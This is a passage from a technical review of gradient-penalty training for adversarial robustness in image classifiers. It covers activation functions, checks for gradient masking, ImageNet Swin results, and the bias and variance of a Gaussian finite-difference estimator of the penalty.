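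Etmann's argument that averaging over a batch tames the jumps is therefore only partly reassuring. Averaging makes the penalty itself smoother, but the computed derivative still omits the effect of switching units on and off. *Hierarchical Zero-Order Optimization for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the second derivative of ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike at zero, which backpropagation on individual examples misses. The second derivative of GELU is finite and spread over a range of inputs, with a peak of about 0.8. Each example near the bend then contributes to the derivative, and the average comes out right. (A finite difference can also register a kink, if its step is long enough to cross it.)

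In a ReLU network, then, training can lower the exact penalty by changing the size of the weights and the predicted probabilities, but the penalty's gradient carries no information about where to move the kinks. Shrinking the weights also flattens the logits, which could be why clean accuracy fell so far. This explanation of the ResNet-50 result is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, for several reasons.

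GELU and SiLU are smooth, unlike ReLU, but they also let small negative values through, so a unit with a negative input still passes on some gradient. Tests with a leaky ReLU, which has a kink but also a slope on the negative side, would help to separate the effects of these two properties.

The published configuration for the ResNet-50 runs gives both weights as 0.5, so the ReLU network failed under a relatively weaker penalty than the one the Swin-B trained with successfully. But the ReLU network's peak learning rate was twice that of the penalised Swin-B. A lower rate might have prevented the failure, and Varga and colleagues did not have this problem with their ReLU networks.

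An experiment on CIFAR-10 in the appendix used a PreActResNet-18, a small network that normally has ReLU activations, and the description doesn't mention replacing them. At 8/255, the penalised network kept 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 42.05% for adversarial training, and had much higher clean accuracy, 77.74% against 69.81%. If this network did use ReLU, kinks alone do not make the penalty fail. Both networks fell below the average robust accuracy of 53.44% that Bunzel found across 98 models on this benchmark.

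With this recipe on ImageNet, whether the penalty worked depended on the activation function. This practical conclusion is firmer than the theoretical one. Most recent architectures use smooth activations, so the problem mainly affects older networks such as the standard ResNets.

### The optimiser, the warm-up and the weight

Training could also fail with smooth networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that they needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The norm of the input gradient changes drastically at the start of training. With a non-adaptive optimiser, or too high a learning rate early on, accuracy crashed at the penalty weights needed to rival adversarial training. They suggest that this is another reason earlier work got poor results.

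The Swin-B was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a peak learning rate of 0.000625, half that of the adversarial recipe. The learning rate warmed up from 0.00001, and the penalty's weight rose linearly over the first five epochs. The penalty removed the need to design an attack for training, but it added sensitive settings of its own.

A heavier penalty increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the finished Swin-B for 30 more epochs with different values of λ, weighting the penalty by λ and the ordinary loss by 2 − λ. Raising λ from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy from 51.58% to 52.48%, the highest they reached, and lowered clean accuracy from 77.78% to about 76.2%. At λ = 1.2 the penalised network is slightly more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one, but at λ = 1.4 it is less accurate on clean images and still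 less robust.

### Checks against gradient masking

A low penalty can also come from gradient masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured a standard ResNet-50 that withstood a ten-step PGD attack on 0.25% of images. The gradient's average l1 norm was 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the rest, but AutoAttack fooled the network on every image that had withstood PGD.

The penalised Swin-B passed a series of checks for this problem:

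- **More attacks.** Adding the further attacks in AutoAttack's extended version raised the success rate by only 0.08 points.
- **Longer attacks.** Doubling the number of steps from 100 to 200, for every attack except Square, added 0.02 points.
- **Larger budgets.** Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.
- **Transferred attacks.** Images made to attack the adversarially trained Swin-B left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy. The same 100-step PGD attack left it with 54% when it used the penalised network's own gradients.

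The transfer result helps test for gradient masking because a substitute's gradients usually work better than the target's own when masking is present. The test used only one substitute, but AutoAttack also includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so masking is unlikely to explain the 51.58%. None of these checks rules out a stronger attack.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the penalty with adversarial training that takes a single gradient step. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had shown that the two are equivalent to first order, but at this budget they behaved very differently. The network trained on single steps lost its robustness after epoch 43. At epoch 57 it still had 52% accuracy against the one-step attack but only 9.78% against 100-step PGD. A network can lower its loss at the end of one predictable step by curving the loss surface, without making it flatter around the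 image. The penalty measures the slope at the image, so curving the surface further out does not reduce it. The penalised network showed no such collapse.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

The two robust Swin-B networks are almost equally smooth at the clean images. Their input gradients have the same average Euclidean norm, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. The largest curvature of the loss averages 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, but is around a million for the ordinary network.

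The penalised and adversarially trained networks differ away from the clean images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the straight path from each image to its attacked version and found that the gradient norm and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network. They also measured how far the loss departs from a straight line between two randomly perturbed copies of an image. On average, this departure was more than twice as large with the penalty as with adversarial training, though both were far below the ordinary network's.

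This fits the old objection that a penalty at x controls the loss only very near x, and Finlay and Oberman's bound, which also requires a small linearisation error. The network never trained on an attacked image, so smooth activations and ordinary training choices evidently extend the penalty's effect well away from x, though training on PGD examples protects the network farther out.

Ten more epochs of training, with the gradient penalised at images with added Gaussian noise, raised robust accuracy by about 0.4 points, recovering little of the difference. This suggests that the steep regions lie in particular directions that random noise seldom samples. Penalising the gradient at PGD-attacked images gave a robust accuracy of 56.49%, slightly better than adversarial training, but that run started from the adversarially trained network and needed the attack, so it lost the penalty's main computational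 advantage.

### Aligning gradients with edges

The gradients of both robust networks are concentrated on an image's edges, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried training for that pattern directly. They rewarded similarity between the direction of a class logit's gradient and a map of the image's edges, without limiting the gradient's size. This network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy. The same approach failed with the gradient of the loss.

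Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, tested a related idea on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They aligned the loss gradient with the input and with features inside the network, and reported that, under a version of the PGD attack, this gave up to 15.2% better results than adversarial training. They attacked only images that all the networks classified correctly, so the figures are hard to compare with standard robust accuracy. The alignment in the first layer also fell from about 0.94 on training images to between 0.47 and 0.54 on test images, where 1 is perfect alignment.

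A network whose input gradients resemble the image may still categorize images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' categories. Across 17 other robust networks, including two from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, average agreement with people was 67.3%, compared with 81.3% agreement among people.

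### Standing in 2026

Reznik and colleagues also list AutoAttack results for these networks at 4/255, all on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. They did not repeat the training, but their results let readers compare the released models with adversarially trained networks of the same architecture.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 79.1 | 53.1 |
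| Swin-B, adversarially trained, 2022 | 75.3 | 38.8 |
| Swin-B, adversarially trained, 2024 | 77.6 | 57.7 |
| Swin-L, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 79.6 | 55.5 |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained, 2024 | 79.0 | 61.4 |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained by Liu and colleagues | 79.7 | 62.3 |

The gap to the best adversarially trained network is 4.6 points for Swin-B, almost the same as in the original comparison, and 6.8 points for the larger Swin-L. With 1,000 images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference between the two gaps could be chance. The training recipe matters a lot, since the weak Swin-B from 2022 is nearly 19 points below the other adversarially trained Swin-B.

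The highest ImageNet entry in Bunzel's July 2026 survey is an adversarially trained Swin-L with 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. It uses MeanSparse, an added operation that suppresses small variations in the network's features. Its robust accuracy is 10.5 points above that of the penalised Swin-B, but part of the difference comes from the larger network. The 62.12% may also be somewhat high, since on CIFAR-10 RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network at 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse. The leaderboard is also not a complete record of the field, since its newest model dates from 2024.

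More recent work has used the exact penalty mainly as a baseline. *DREG* (2026) compared the squared l2 penalty on the input gradient with a penalty on the derivatives of individual layers, and the input-gradient penalty consistently did worse. *DREG* argues that layers can amplify or distort a signal even when the gradient of the whole network is well behaved. This matters for robustness if the effects of different layers cancel at x but not at a nearby point. The comparison is not direct evidence against the ImageNet result, which used the l1 norm and a recipe tuned for it.

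A common objection to penalties of this kind is that second derivatives take too much computation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, wanted to stabilise attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. In their tests on a small subset of ImageNet, an explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy but took roughly four times as long as their own method, which uses a large learning rate to reduce curvature. They consider such overheads prohibitive for large models. The overhead was lower in the Swin-B experiments, where training with the exact gradient penalty took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. That is practical for a network of that size, though a faster estimate would still be useful.

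## The one-sample Gaussian estimator and its bias

The exact penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. The one-sample Gaussian estimator needs no input gradient at all. It moves the input a little in a random direction and measures how much the loss changes, replacing the squared norm ‖g‖² with

(ℓ(x + σz) − ℓ(x))² / σ²

Here z is a vector of d independent standard normal values, and σ is the step size. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, analysed the same estimator for models with many outputs and traced similar results to a 1994 paper by Webb.

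### The training step and its cost

For each training example, the software does the following:

1. It draws a new z.
2. It runs two forward passes, with the same parameters and label, to get ℓ(x) and ℓ(x + σz).
3. It subtracts the first loss from the second to get Δ, and adds (λ/2)Δ²/σ² to ℓ(x).
4. It backpropagates from this total to the parameters, through both evaluations.

The derivative of Δ²/σ² with respect to the parameters is

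(2Δ/σ²) (∇_θ ℓ(x + σz) − ∇_θ ℓ(x))

A descent step on this term pulls the clean and perturbed losses together by lowering the higher one and raising the lower one. As σ shrinks, the term's gradient approaches 2(g·z)Mz, where M is the matrix of mixed second derivatives from the exact penalty. The average of this limit over z is 2Mg, the exact penalty's gradient, even though the software computes only first derivatives.

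The single backward call in the last step covers two evaluations, so the method takes four passes through the network, as many as Flake and Pearlmutter's algorithm for the exact penalty. The estimator therefore saves little computation. Its main advantages are that it works with fused operators that have no second derivative, doesn't have to store the intermediate values of a backward pass for later differentiation, and can process x and x + σz in one batch.

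Any random element of the network must be the same in both evaluations. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen units during training. If the two evaluations switch off different units, their losses would differ even without a perturbation, and dividing by the small σ² greatly magnifies that difference.

### Why a random direction gives the squared norm

For small σ, the loss changes by about σ(g·z), so the estimator is close to (g·z)². Expanding the square gives

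(g·z)² = Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢgⱼzᵢzⱼ

Different entries of z are independent and have mean zero, so zᵢzⱼ averages zero when i and j differ. When they are equal, zᵢ² averages 1. Only the diagonal terms remain:

E[(g·z)²] = Σᵢ gᵢ² = ‖g‖²

Individual draws scatter widely around this average, but training averages over many examples and steps.

This is a special case of Hutchinson's trace estimator, a 1989 method for estimating a matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. For any square matrix A, the expected value of zᵀAz is tr A if the entries of z are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1. Setting A = ggᵀ gives the result above. Setting A = JᵀJ gives the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) uses this version with Gaussian z in an adversarial defence.

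An estimator can also apply the randomness to the outputs. *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (2026) gives each output a random sign, adds the signed outputs and penalises the squared gradient norm of the sum. This avoids a separate backward pass for every output, but training still has to differentiate through the remaining pass. Perturbing the input and taking a finite difference avoids that second differentiation too.

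### The bias of a finite step

With a finite σ, the estimator also picks up curvature. Let H be the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and let T(z, z, z) be the third derivative along z. For a smooth loss,

(ℓ(x + σz) − ℓ(x))/σ = g·z + (σ/2) zᵀHz + (σ²/6) T(z, z, z) + …

The estimator is the square of this expression. When we average over z, every product with an odd number of factors of z vanishes, because z and −z are equally likely. This removes the cross term between g·z and zᵀHz, which is of order σ. Two terms of order σ² remain.

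The first is the average of (zᵀHz)²/4. In coordinates that make H diagonal, with eigenvalues h₁ to h_d, zᵀHz is the sum of hᵢzᵢ². This sum has mean tr H and variance 2 tr(H²), so the mean of its square is (tr H)² + 2 tr(H²).

The other is the average of (g·z)T(z, z, z)/3. For a standard normal vector, multiplying a function by g·z and averaging gives the same result as averaging the function's derivative along g. Here that result is g·∇(tr H), the rate at which the trace of the Hessian changes as the input moves along g. Altogether,

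E[estimate] = ‖g‖² + σ² [ (tr H)²/4 + tr(H²)/2 + g·∇(tr H) ] + terms of order σ⁴

The first term in the brackets can be large in high dimensions because the trace adds up d curvatures. For example, a loss on CIFAR-10 images has d = 3,072. If ‖g‖ = 1 and the curvature is a small 0.01 in every direction, then H = 0.01I, tr H = 30.72, and the three terms are 235.93, 0.15 and 0. The bias is 0.024 at σ = 0.01, or 2.4% of ‖g‖². At σ = 0.1 it is 2.36, or 236%, so most of the penalty comes from curvature.

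The bias is this large because a Gaussian perturbation is much longer than σ. Its typical length is σ√d, which is 5.5 at σ = 0.1, but its component along g is typically only about σ. The slope therefore changes the loss by about 0.1, while curvature across all 3,072 directions adds about 0.15. At σ = 0.01, the perturbation is about 0.55 long, close to the usual l2 attack budget of 0.5.

Scarvelis and Solomon give the wrong order for this error. In their Theorem 3.2, σ²‖J‖² equals the average squared change in the output plus a remainder of order σ². Because σ²‖J‖² is also of order σ², the theorem as printed allows an error as large as the quantity itself, however small σ is. Their proof reaches a remainder of order σ³ and then weakens it to σ². For smooth functions, the cubic terms average to zero and the remainder is of order σ⁴, so the error after dividing by σ² is of order σ². If the first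 derivative changes at a bounded rate but is not smooth, the remainder is generally of order σ³. In both cases, the estimator converges to the right value as σ shrinks.

### Central differences

A central difference removes the two Hessian terms by comparing the losses on either side of x:

(ℓ(x + σz) − ℓ(x − σz))² / (4σ²)

The quadratic term zᵀHz is the same for z and −z, so the subtraction cancels it. The average becomes ‖g‖² + σ² g·∇(tr H), plus terms of order σ⁴. In the example with H = 0.01I, the bias disappears at every σ.

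The remaining term comes from smoothing. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) perturbs a network's weights instead of its inputs, but the same algebra applies. Multiplying a random finite difference by z and averaging gives the exact gradient of a smoothed function, which is the original function averaged over Gaussian perturbations of size σ. The squared norm of this gradient is ‖g‖² + σ² g·∇(tr H), to the same order. A central difference therefore estimates the slope of the loss averaged over a neighbourhood of x.

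Central differences need a third evaluation, because training still uses the clean loss ℓ(x). That makes six passes in total. Training on the average of the two perturbed losses would save two passes but would also add a penalty on tr H to the objective.

Removing the curvature bias may not be desirable. Finlay and Oberman argue that the error of a finite difference helps robustness, because it indirectly controls the linearisation error. In *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) deliberately penalised curvature by computing a Jacobian penalty at noisy inputs. The noise adds a term proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the model's Hessian, the counterpart of tr(H²). On MNIST, their best networks had a test error of 1.31% with the plain Jacobian penalty and 1.19% with the noise added. These figures are for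 clean digits and don't measure robustness to attacks.

The Gaussian estimator's curvature penalty is poorly suited to robustness because it mostly measures curvature in directions that make little difference to an attacker. A curvature of 0.01 in all 3,072 directions adds 236σ² to the average penalty, the same amount as a curvature of 17.7 in one direction and zero in the rest. But an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can use the curvature to raise the loss by only about 0.001 in the first case, compared with 2.2 in the second.

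### Choosing the step size

Shrinking σ reduces the curvature bias, but it also shrinks the difference between the two losses, so rounding error matters more. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, while those in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural network training, are 0.0078 apart. When the change in the loss is much larger than this spacing u, rounding both losses adds u²/(6σ²) to the estimate on average. The table gives the bias as a percentage of ‖g‖² for the same example, assuming that the loss is between 1 and 2 and that only the two final losses are rounded.

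| σ | Bias from curvature | Bias from bfloat16 rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 236% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.02% | 520% |

At σ = 0.001 the loss typically changes by about 0.001, much less than the bfloat16 spacing of 0.0078. About nine times in ten, both losses round to the same number and the penalty is zero. Otherwise they differ by 0.0078 and the penalty is 61, although the true value is about 1. The best σ for bfloat16 in this example is about 0.014, where curvature and rounding each contribute a bias of about 5%. A central difference at σ = 0.1 would avoid nearly all of both biases.

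In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the final losses adds a bias of less than a millionth of ‖g‖², even at σ = 0.0001. Errors also build up through the layers, but even if they made each loss a hundred times less precise, the bias would be only about 0.2%. Values of σ between 0.0001 and 0.01 would therefore work well in this example.

Computing only the final loss in 32 bits does not solve the problem if the layers use bfloat16. Rounding can even erase the perturbation before it reaches the first layer. Bfloat16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart, so the perturbation must exceed half that distance to change a pixel value already stored in that format. At σ = 0.001, about 95% of such values do not change.

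The best σ also depends on the network's curvature, which isn't known in advance. *Keeping Score* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in simulation-based inference, where computing an exact nested gradient could add about 80% to the computation for each batch. It replaced that gradient with finite differences and chose the step sizes by matching a small set of exact gradients at the start of training. The same method would work for σ, with ‖g‖² computed exactly on a few batches and compared with the average estimate at several values of σ.

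Checking σ only at the start of training may not be enough, because training can change the curvature enormously, as it did in the Swin-B experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. A σ that suits the finished network could be far too large for the initial one.

A step size chosen for unit directions can't be used directly as σ for Gaussian draws. *Adversarial Boot Camp* (Campbell, Finlay and Oberman, 2020) used a default finite-difference step of 0.1 along a unit direction. A Gaussian perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 0.1 when σ is about 0.0018.

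### Kinks in ReLU networks

With ReLU activations, a finite step can capture the effect of units switching on and off, which the derivative of the exact penalty misses. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives an extreme case in which the exact penalty, applied to the gradient of a ReLU network's score, gives the biases no training signal.

If the loss is again the output of a single unit, max(0, x + b), and x + b = −0.05, then the unit is off. The exact slope is zero, and so is the derivative of the squared slope with respect to b. A perturbation with σ = 0.1 switches the unit on whenever z is above 0.5, which happens in 31% of draws. The estimator averages 0.21 over all draws, and its derivative with respect to b averages about 4. Gradient descent therefore lowers b, which moves the kink away from the example.

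The estimator also gives the correct derivative on average across examples. With inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, backpropagation through the finite difference gives an average derivative of 0.5, provided σ is small compared with the range of inputs. The exact penalty gave zero for the same inputs. The finite difference works because the loss is continuous, so moving the kink changes the two losses gradually, whereas the slope jumps.

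Kinks in the loss make σ harder to choose. As σ shrinks, fewer examples cross a kink, and those that do contribute derivatives that grow in proportion to 1/σ, so the training signal becomes rarer and more erratic. The average error also shrinks in proportion to σ, rather than σ² as it does for a smooth loss, because the estimate can be wrong by a fixed amount near a kink and the share of examples near a kink is proportional to σ.

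These calculations suggest that the estimator could avoid part of the failure that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw with ReLU, but do not show that a large ReLU network would train well. Scarvelis and Solomon replaced ReLU with ELU, a smoother function, and found that differentiable activations were crucial for accurate solutions in their validation tests.

### How this differs from training on noisy inputs

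An older technique adds Gaussian noise to the training inputs and minimises the loss at x + σz. It uses the same perturbed input as the estimator but has a different effect. Averaging the expansion of the loss over z gives

E[ℓ(x + σz)] = ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) tr H + terms of order σ⁴

The slope drops out of noise training because it changes the loss by opposite amounts along z and −z, which cancel in the average. The estimator squares the change before averaging, so the two contributions add. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, noise training would add no penalty however steep the loss was, while the estimator would average exactly ‖g‖².

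Rifai and colleagues show that the trace formula applies to any smooth loss, and Lyu and colleagues used it to distinguish noise training from their own gradient penalties. A single noisy copy of each example is enough for training, because the gradient from one draw is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the averaged loss. In *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023) make this point for noise on the weights.

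The two methods are easy to confuse because of a well-known result by Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. For a model with one output f(x), a target t and the squared error ½(f(x) − t)², noise adds

(σ²/2) [ ‖∇f‖² + (f(x) − t) tr(∇²f) ]

Webb had already derived a penalty of this form. (Bishop prints the second term with an extra factor of ½, which doesn't affect the argument.) The first term is a Jacobian penalty. The second can be negative, and Rifai and colleagues warn that it may encourage very high curvature if the model's predictions are too high or too low on average.

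Bishop showed that the second term disappears at the minimum. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, f(x) approaches the average target for inputs like x, to within an error of order σ². The average of f(x) − t over the targets is then also of order σ², which makes the second term of order σ⁴. For small noise, the two objectives are therefore equivalent at their minimum, but not throughout training.

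Orvieto and colleagues found two other conditions that remove the curvature term: the model's second derivatives have zero trace, as in a ReLU network within each linear region, or the model can fit every training example exactly, so that f(x) − t is zero. They add noise to the weights, but the expansion has the same form for noise on the inputs.

The Jacobian penalty that remains is different from the squared gradient of the loss. For the squared error,

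‖g‖² = (f(x) − t)² ‖∇f‖²

When the model fits an example exactly, the squared loss gradient is zero, but the Jacobian penalty is still ‖∇f‖². Campbell and colleagues make the same distinction. They penalise the model's own gradient because they want the model to behave like an average over Gaussian noise, which requires smoothness in all directions.

The two penalties are more closely related with cross-entropy. For the same linear two-class classifier, with a logit margin of w·x and a probability p for the correct class, the squared norm of the loss's input gradient is (1 − p)²‖w‖², and the trace of its input Hessian is p(1 − p)‖w‖².

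| Probability of the correct class | ‖g‖² / ‖w‖² | tr H / ‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 |

The gradient penalty is strongest on misclassified examples, while the penalty from noise training is strongest on uncertain ones, whichever class is correct. If the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels, the two penalties agree on average. When the model gives one class a probability of 0.9, that label is correct 90% of the time, and the average of ‖g‖² is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 in units of ‖w‖². Bishop's cross-entropy penalty is this average. But each training image has only one label, so this averaging does not happen when a network has fitted its training labels with high confidence. If the correct label has probability p = 0.999, the trace of the Hessian is 999 times the squared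 gradient.

In *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization*, Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used a similar cancellation to replace added noise with a gradient penalty on the network that distinguishes real images from generated ones. They preferred the penalty partly because sampling noise in high dimensions adds a lot of variance to training.

Noise training can produce robust models in some settings. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) proved in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* that noise training with the right noise level gives the best worst-case linear denoiser for signals in a subspace. They describe the earlier evidence for classifiers as mixed: several groups found that noise increased adversarial robustness, but Carlini and Wagner found the gains small compared with those from adversarial training.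 These results do not apply to the Gaussian estimator, because it penalises a different quantity.

### The wrong norm for per-pixel attacks

The estimator measures the Euclidean norm of g, which suits l2 attacks. The l1 norm suits attacks bounded per pixel, so Finlay and Oberman penalise the squared l1 norm of g to defend against those.

More Gaussian draws would not help. The product g·z has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ‖g‖², whatever the individual entries of g are. Two gradients with the same Euclidean norm give exactly the same distribution, so no calculation based on g·z can tell their l1 norms apart. In general,

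‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁ ≤ √d ‖g‖₂

The l1 and l2 norms of g are equal when g has a single nonzero entry, and the l1 norm is √d times larger when all entries have the same size. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and for ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels it is about 388. If a CIFAR-10 classifier has ‖g‖₂ = 1, an attack of 8/255 could raise the loss by between 0.03 and 1.74 to first order, but the estimator's average would be the same across that whole range.

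The mismatch matters less if the ratio of the gradient's l1 norm to its Euclidean norm stays roughly constant during training. A roughly constant ratio would also explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the two penalties about equally effective. If the entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient were normally distributed, the ratio would be about 44, and adjusting λ could compensate for that factor. However, the Gaussian estimator does not directly penalise growth in the ratio.

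In principle, drawing the entries of z from a standard Cauchy distribution would measure the l1 norm, because g·z would then also be Cauchy, with a scale of exactly ‖g‖₁. But a Cauchy distribution has no finite mean or variance, so the squared difference would have no finite average in the linear approximation. Its occasional enormous values would also move some pixels far outside the range where that approximation holds. A finite difference can measure the l1 norm more reliably by moving each pixel according to the sign of its gradient entry, but finding those signs takes a backward pass.

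## The variance of one random sample

The one-sample Gaussian estimator is right on average, apart from its bias, but a single draw can be far off. The noise in the penalty's value is about the same for any number of inputs. But training uses the derivative of that value with respect to the parameters, and the noise in this derivative can grow with the number of inputs. The variance formulas for both are derived mathematically, not measured on trained networks, and they assume a smooth loss and a step size σ small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

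### The value of the penalty

For small σ, the estimate is (g·z)². The product g·z is normal with mean zero and variance ‖g‖², so

(g·z)² = ‖g‖² q

where q is the square of one standard normal value, a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 2. The estimate therefore has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, times its mean, whether the image has ten input values or 150,528. The distribution is lopsided: the median draw is only 0.45 times the true value, and about 5% of draws are more than four times too large. Averaging K independent draws reduces the relative standard deviation to √(2/K), so an error of 10% takes 200 draws.

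The theory of trace estimation gives the same result. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) gives the variance of a Gaussian trace estimate as 2/K times the sum of the matrix's squared eigenvalues. Relative to the squared trace, this variance is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal and largest when only one is nonzero. The matrix ggᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so estimating the squared norm of a single gradient is the method's worst case.

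Epperly and colleagues recommend random signs or vectors of fixed length over Gaussian draws, but for a single gradient the choice makes little difference. Random signs help only if a few inputs dominate the gradient. Fixing the length of z at √d lowers the relative variance from 2 to 2(d − 1)/(d + 2), which is 1.998 for CIFAR-10. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) derives the same expression as an upper bound for random projections of a model's outputs, with the number of classes in place of d, which gives 1.5 for ten classes.

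Training averages the penalty over a batch. If 128 examples have equally steep losses and each gets its own draw, the relative standard deviation of the average is √(2/128), or 0.125. But if one misclassified image has a far steeper loss than the rest, it accounts for nearly all of the average, which is then almost as noisy as a single draw. This can easily happen late in training, because the cross-entropy loss has tiny gradients on examples that the model classifies correctly with high confidence.

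### The parameter gradient

For small σ, one draw gives the parameter gradient 2(g·z)Mz, whose average is the exact 2Mg. Here M is again the matrix of mixed second derivatives. The total variance, summed over all parameters, depends on the average squared length:

E[(g·z)² ‖Mz‖²] = Σ gᵢgⱼ(MᵀM)ₖₗ E[zᵢzⱼzₖzₗ]

The sum runs over all four indices. For independent standard normal values, E[zᵢzⱼzₖzₗ] counts the ways to match the indices in equal pairs. Matching i with j and k with l gives ‖g‖²‖M‖², where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Each of the other two matchings gives ‖Mg‖². Therefore

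E[(g·z)² ‖Mz‖²] = ‖g‖²‖M‖² + 2‖Mg‖²

Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the squared length of the mean, 4‖Mg‖², leaves

total variance = 4(‖g‖²‖M‖² + ‖Mg‖²)

Dividing by 4‖Mg‖² gives the relative variance:

1 + ‖g‖²‖M‖² / ‖Mg‖²

The relative variance is never less than 2, because Mg cannot be longer than ‖M‖‖g‖. It equals 2 when M has rank one and responds only to input changes along g. Every draw then gives an update in the correct direction, and only its length is random. If M is a multiple of the identity, it responds equally to all d directions, and the relative variance is d + 1. It can be even higher if M responds strongly to other directions but only weakly to g.

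### A linear loss with 3,072 inputs

The simplest case with a relative variance of d + 1 is the loss ℓ(x) = w·x. Its input gradient is w, and M is the identity. The exact penalty's gradient is 2w, so the penalty is ordinary weight decay. The finite difference is unbiased for every σ, and one draw z gives the gradient estimate 2(w·z)z.

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the forward gradient from *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022), which estimates a gradient by multiplying a random direction by the slope along it. *Stochastic Variational Optimization* (2018) gives the variance of the i-th entry of this estimate as gᵢ² + ‖g‖². Summing over all d entries gives (d + 1)‖g‖², which matches the formula above.

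The table shows how accurate the update is for images the size of those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The relative error is the typical length of the error divided by the length of the exact update. A cosine of 1 would mean that the update points the same way as the exact one.

| Inputs | Draws averaged | Relative error | Typical cosine with exact update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1 | 55 | 0.018 |
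| 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| 150,528 | 1 | 388 | 0.0026 |
| 150,528 | 128 | 34 | 0.029 |

For CIFAR-10, an update estimated from one random draw is nearly perpendicular to the exact update and typically 55 times too long. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) describes this as taking larger steps in worse directions. Scaling the update down prevents the large steps but does not improve the direction. Shukla and Shin (2023), in *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms*, found the scaling factor that minimises the expected squared error. For Gaussian draws this factor is 1/(d + 2), and it makes the error smaller than that of a zero estimate by only a fraction 1/(d + 2).

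Shukla and Shin also point out that a high dimension makes the estimated direction of the gradient inaccurate, but not its estimated length if the squared lengths of the draws are averaged instead of the vectors. In a test with 256 dimensions and eight draws, the length of the averaged vector was 5.6 times the true gradient norm. Averaging the squared lengths, with a known correction for dimension, gave 0.976 of the true norm.

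### Between the extremes

Weight sharing can reduce the variance. Suppose one filter of 27 weights, covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, slides across a CIFAR-10 image, and the loss adds up its responses with fixed random signs. This loss is still linear in the input, but each weight acts at about 1,000 positions, and much of the noise cancels across them. The relative variance is about 28 instead of 3,073.

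Cross-entropy can also make the total variance look small. For the linear two-class classifier with logit margin w·x and probability p for the correct class, one draw gives

2(1 − p)² [(w·z)z − p(w·z)²x]

As with the exact penalty, the first term flattens the classifier on average and the second makes it more confident. The first term has a relative variance of d + 1. The second term always points along x, so its relative variance is only 2.

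If w has length 4, the margin is 2 and the input has length 30, the second term is on average about 106 times as long as the first. The relative variance of the whole update is then about 2.3, but the part that flattens the classifier still has a relative error of 55. The estimate is accurate mainly for the push towards higher confidence, which can lower the penalty without moving the decision boundary. A low total variance is therefore not enough to show that the estimator helps train a robust classifier efficiently.

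### Random and worst-case directions

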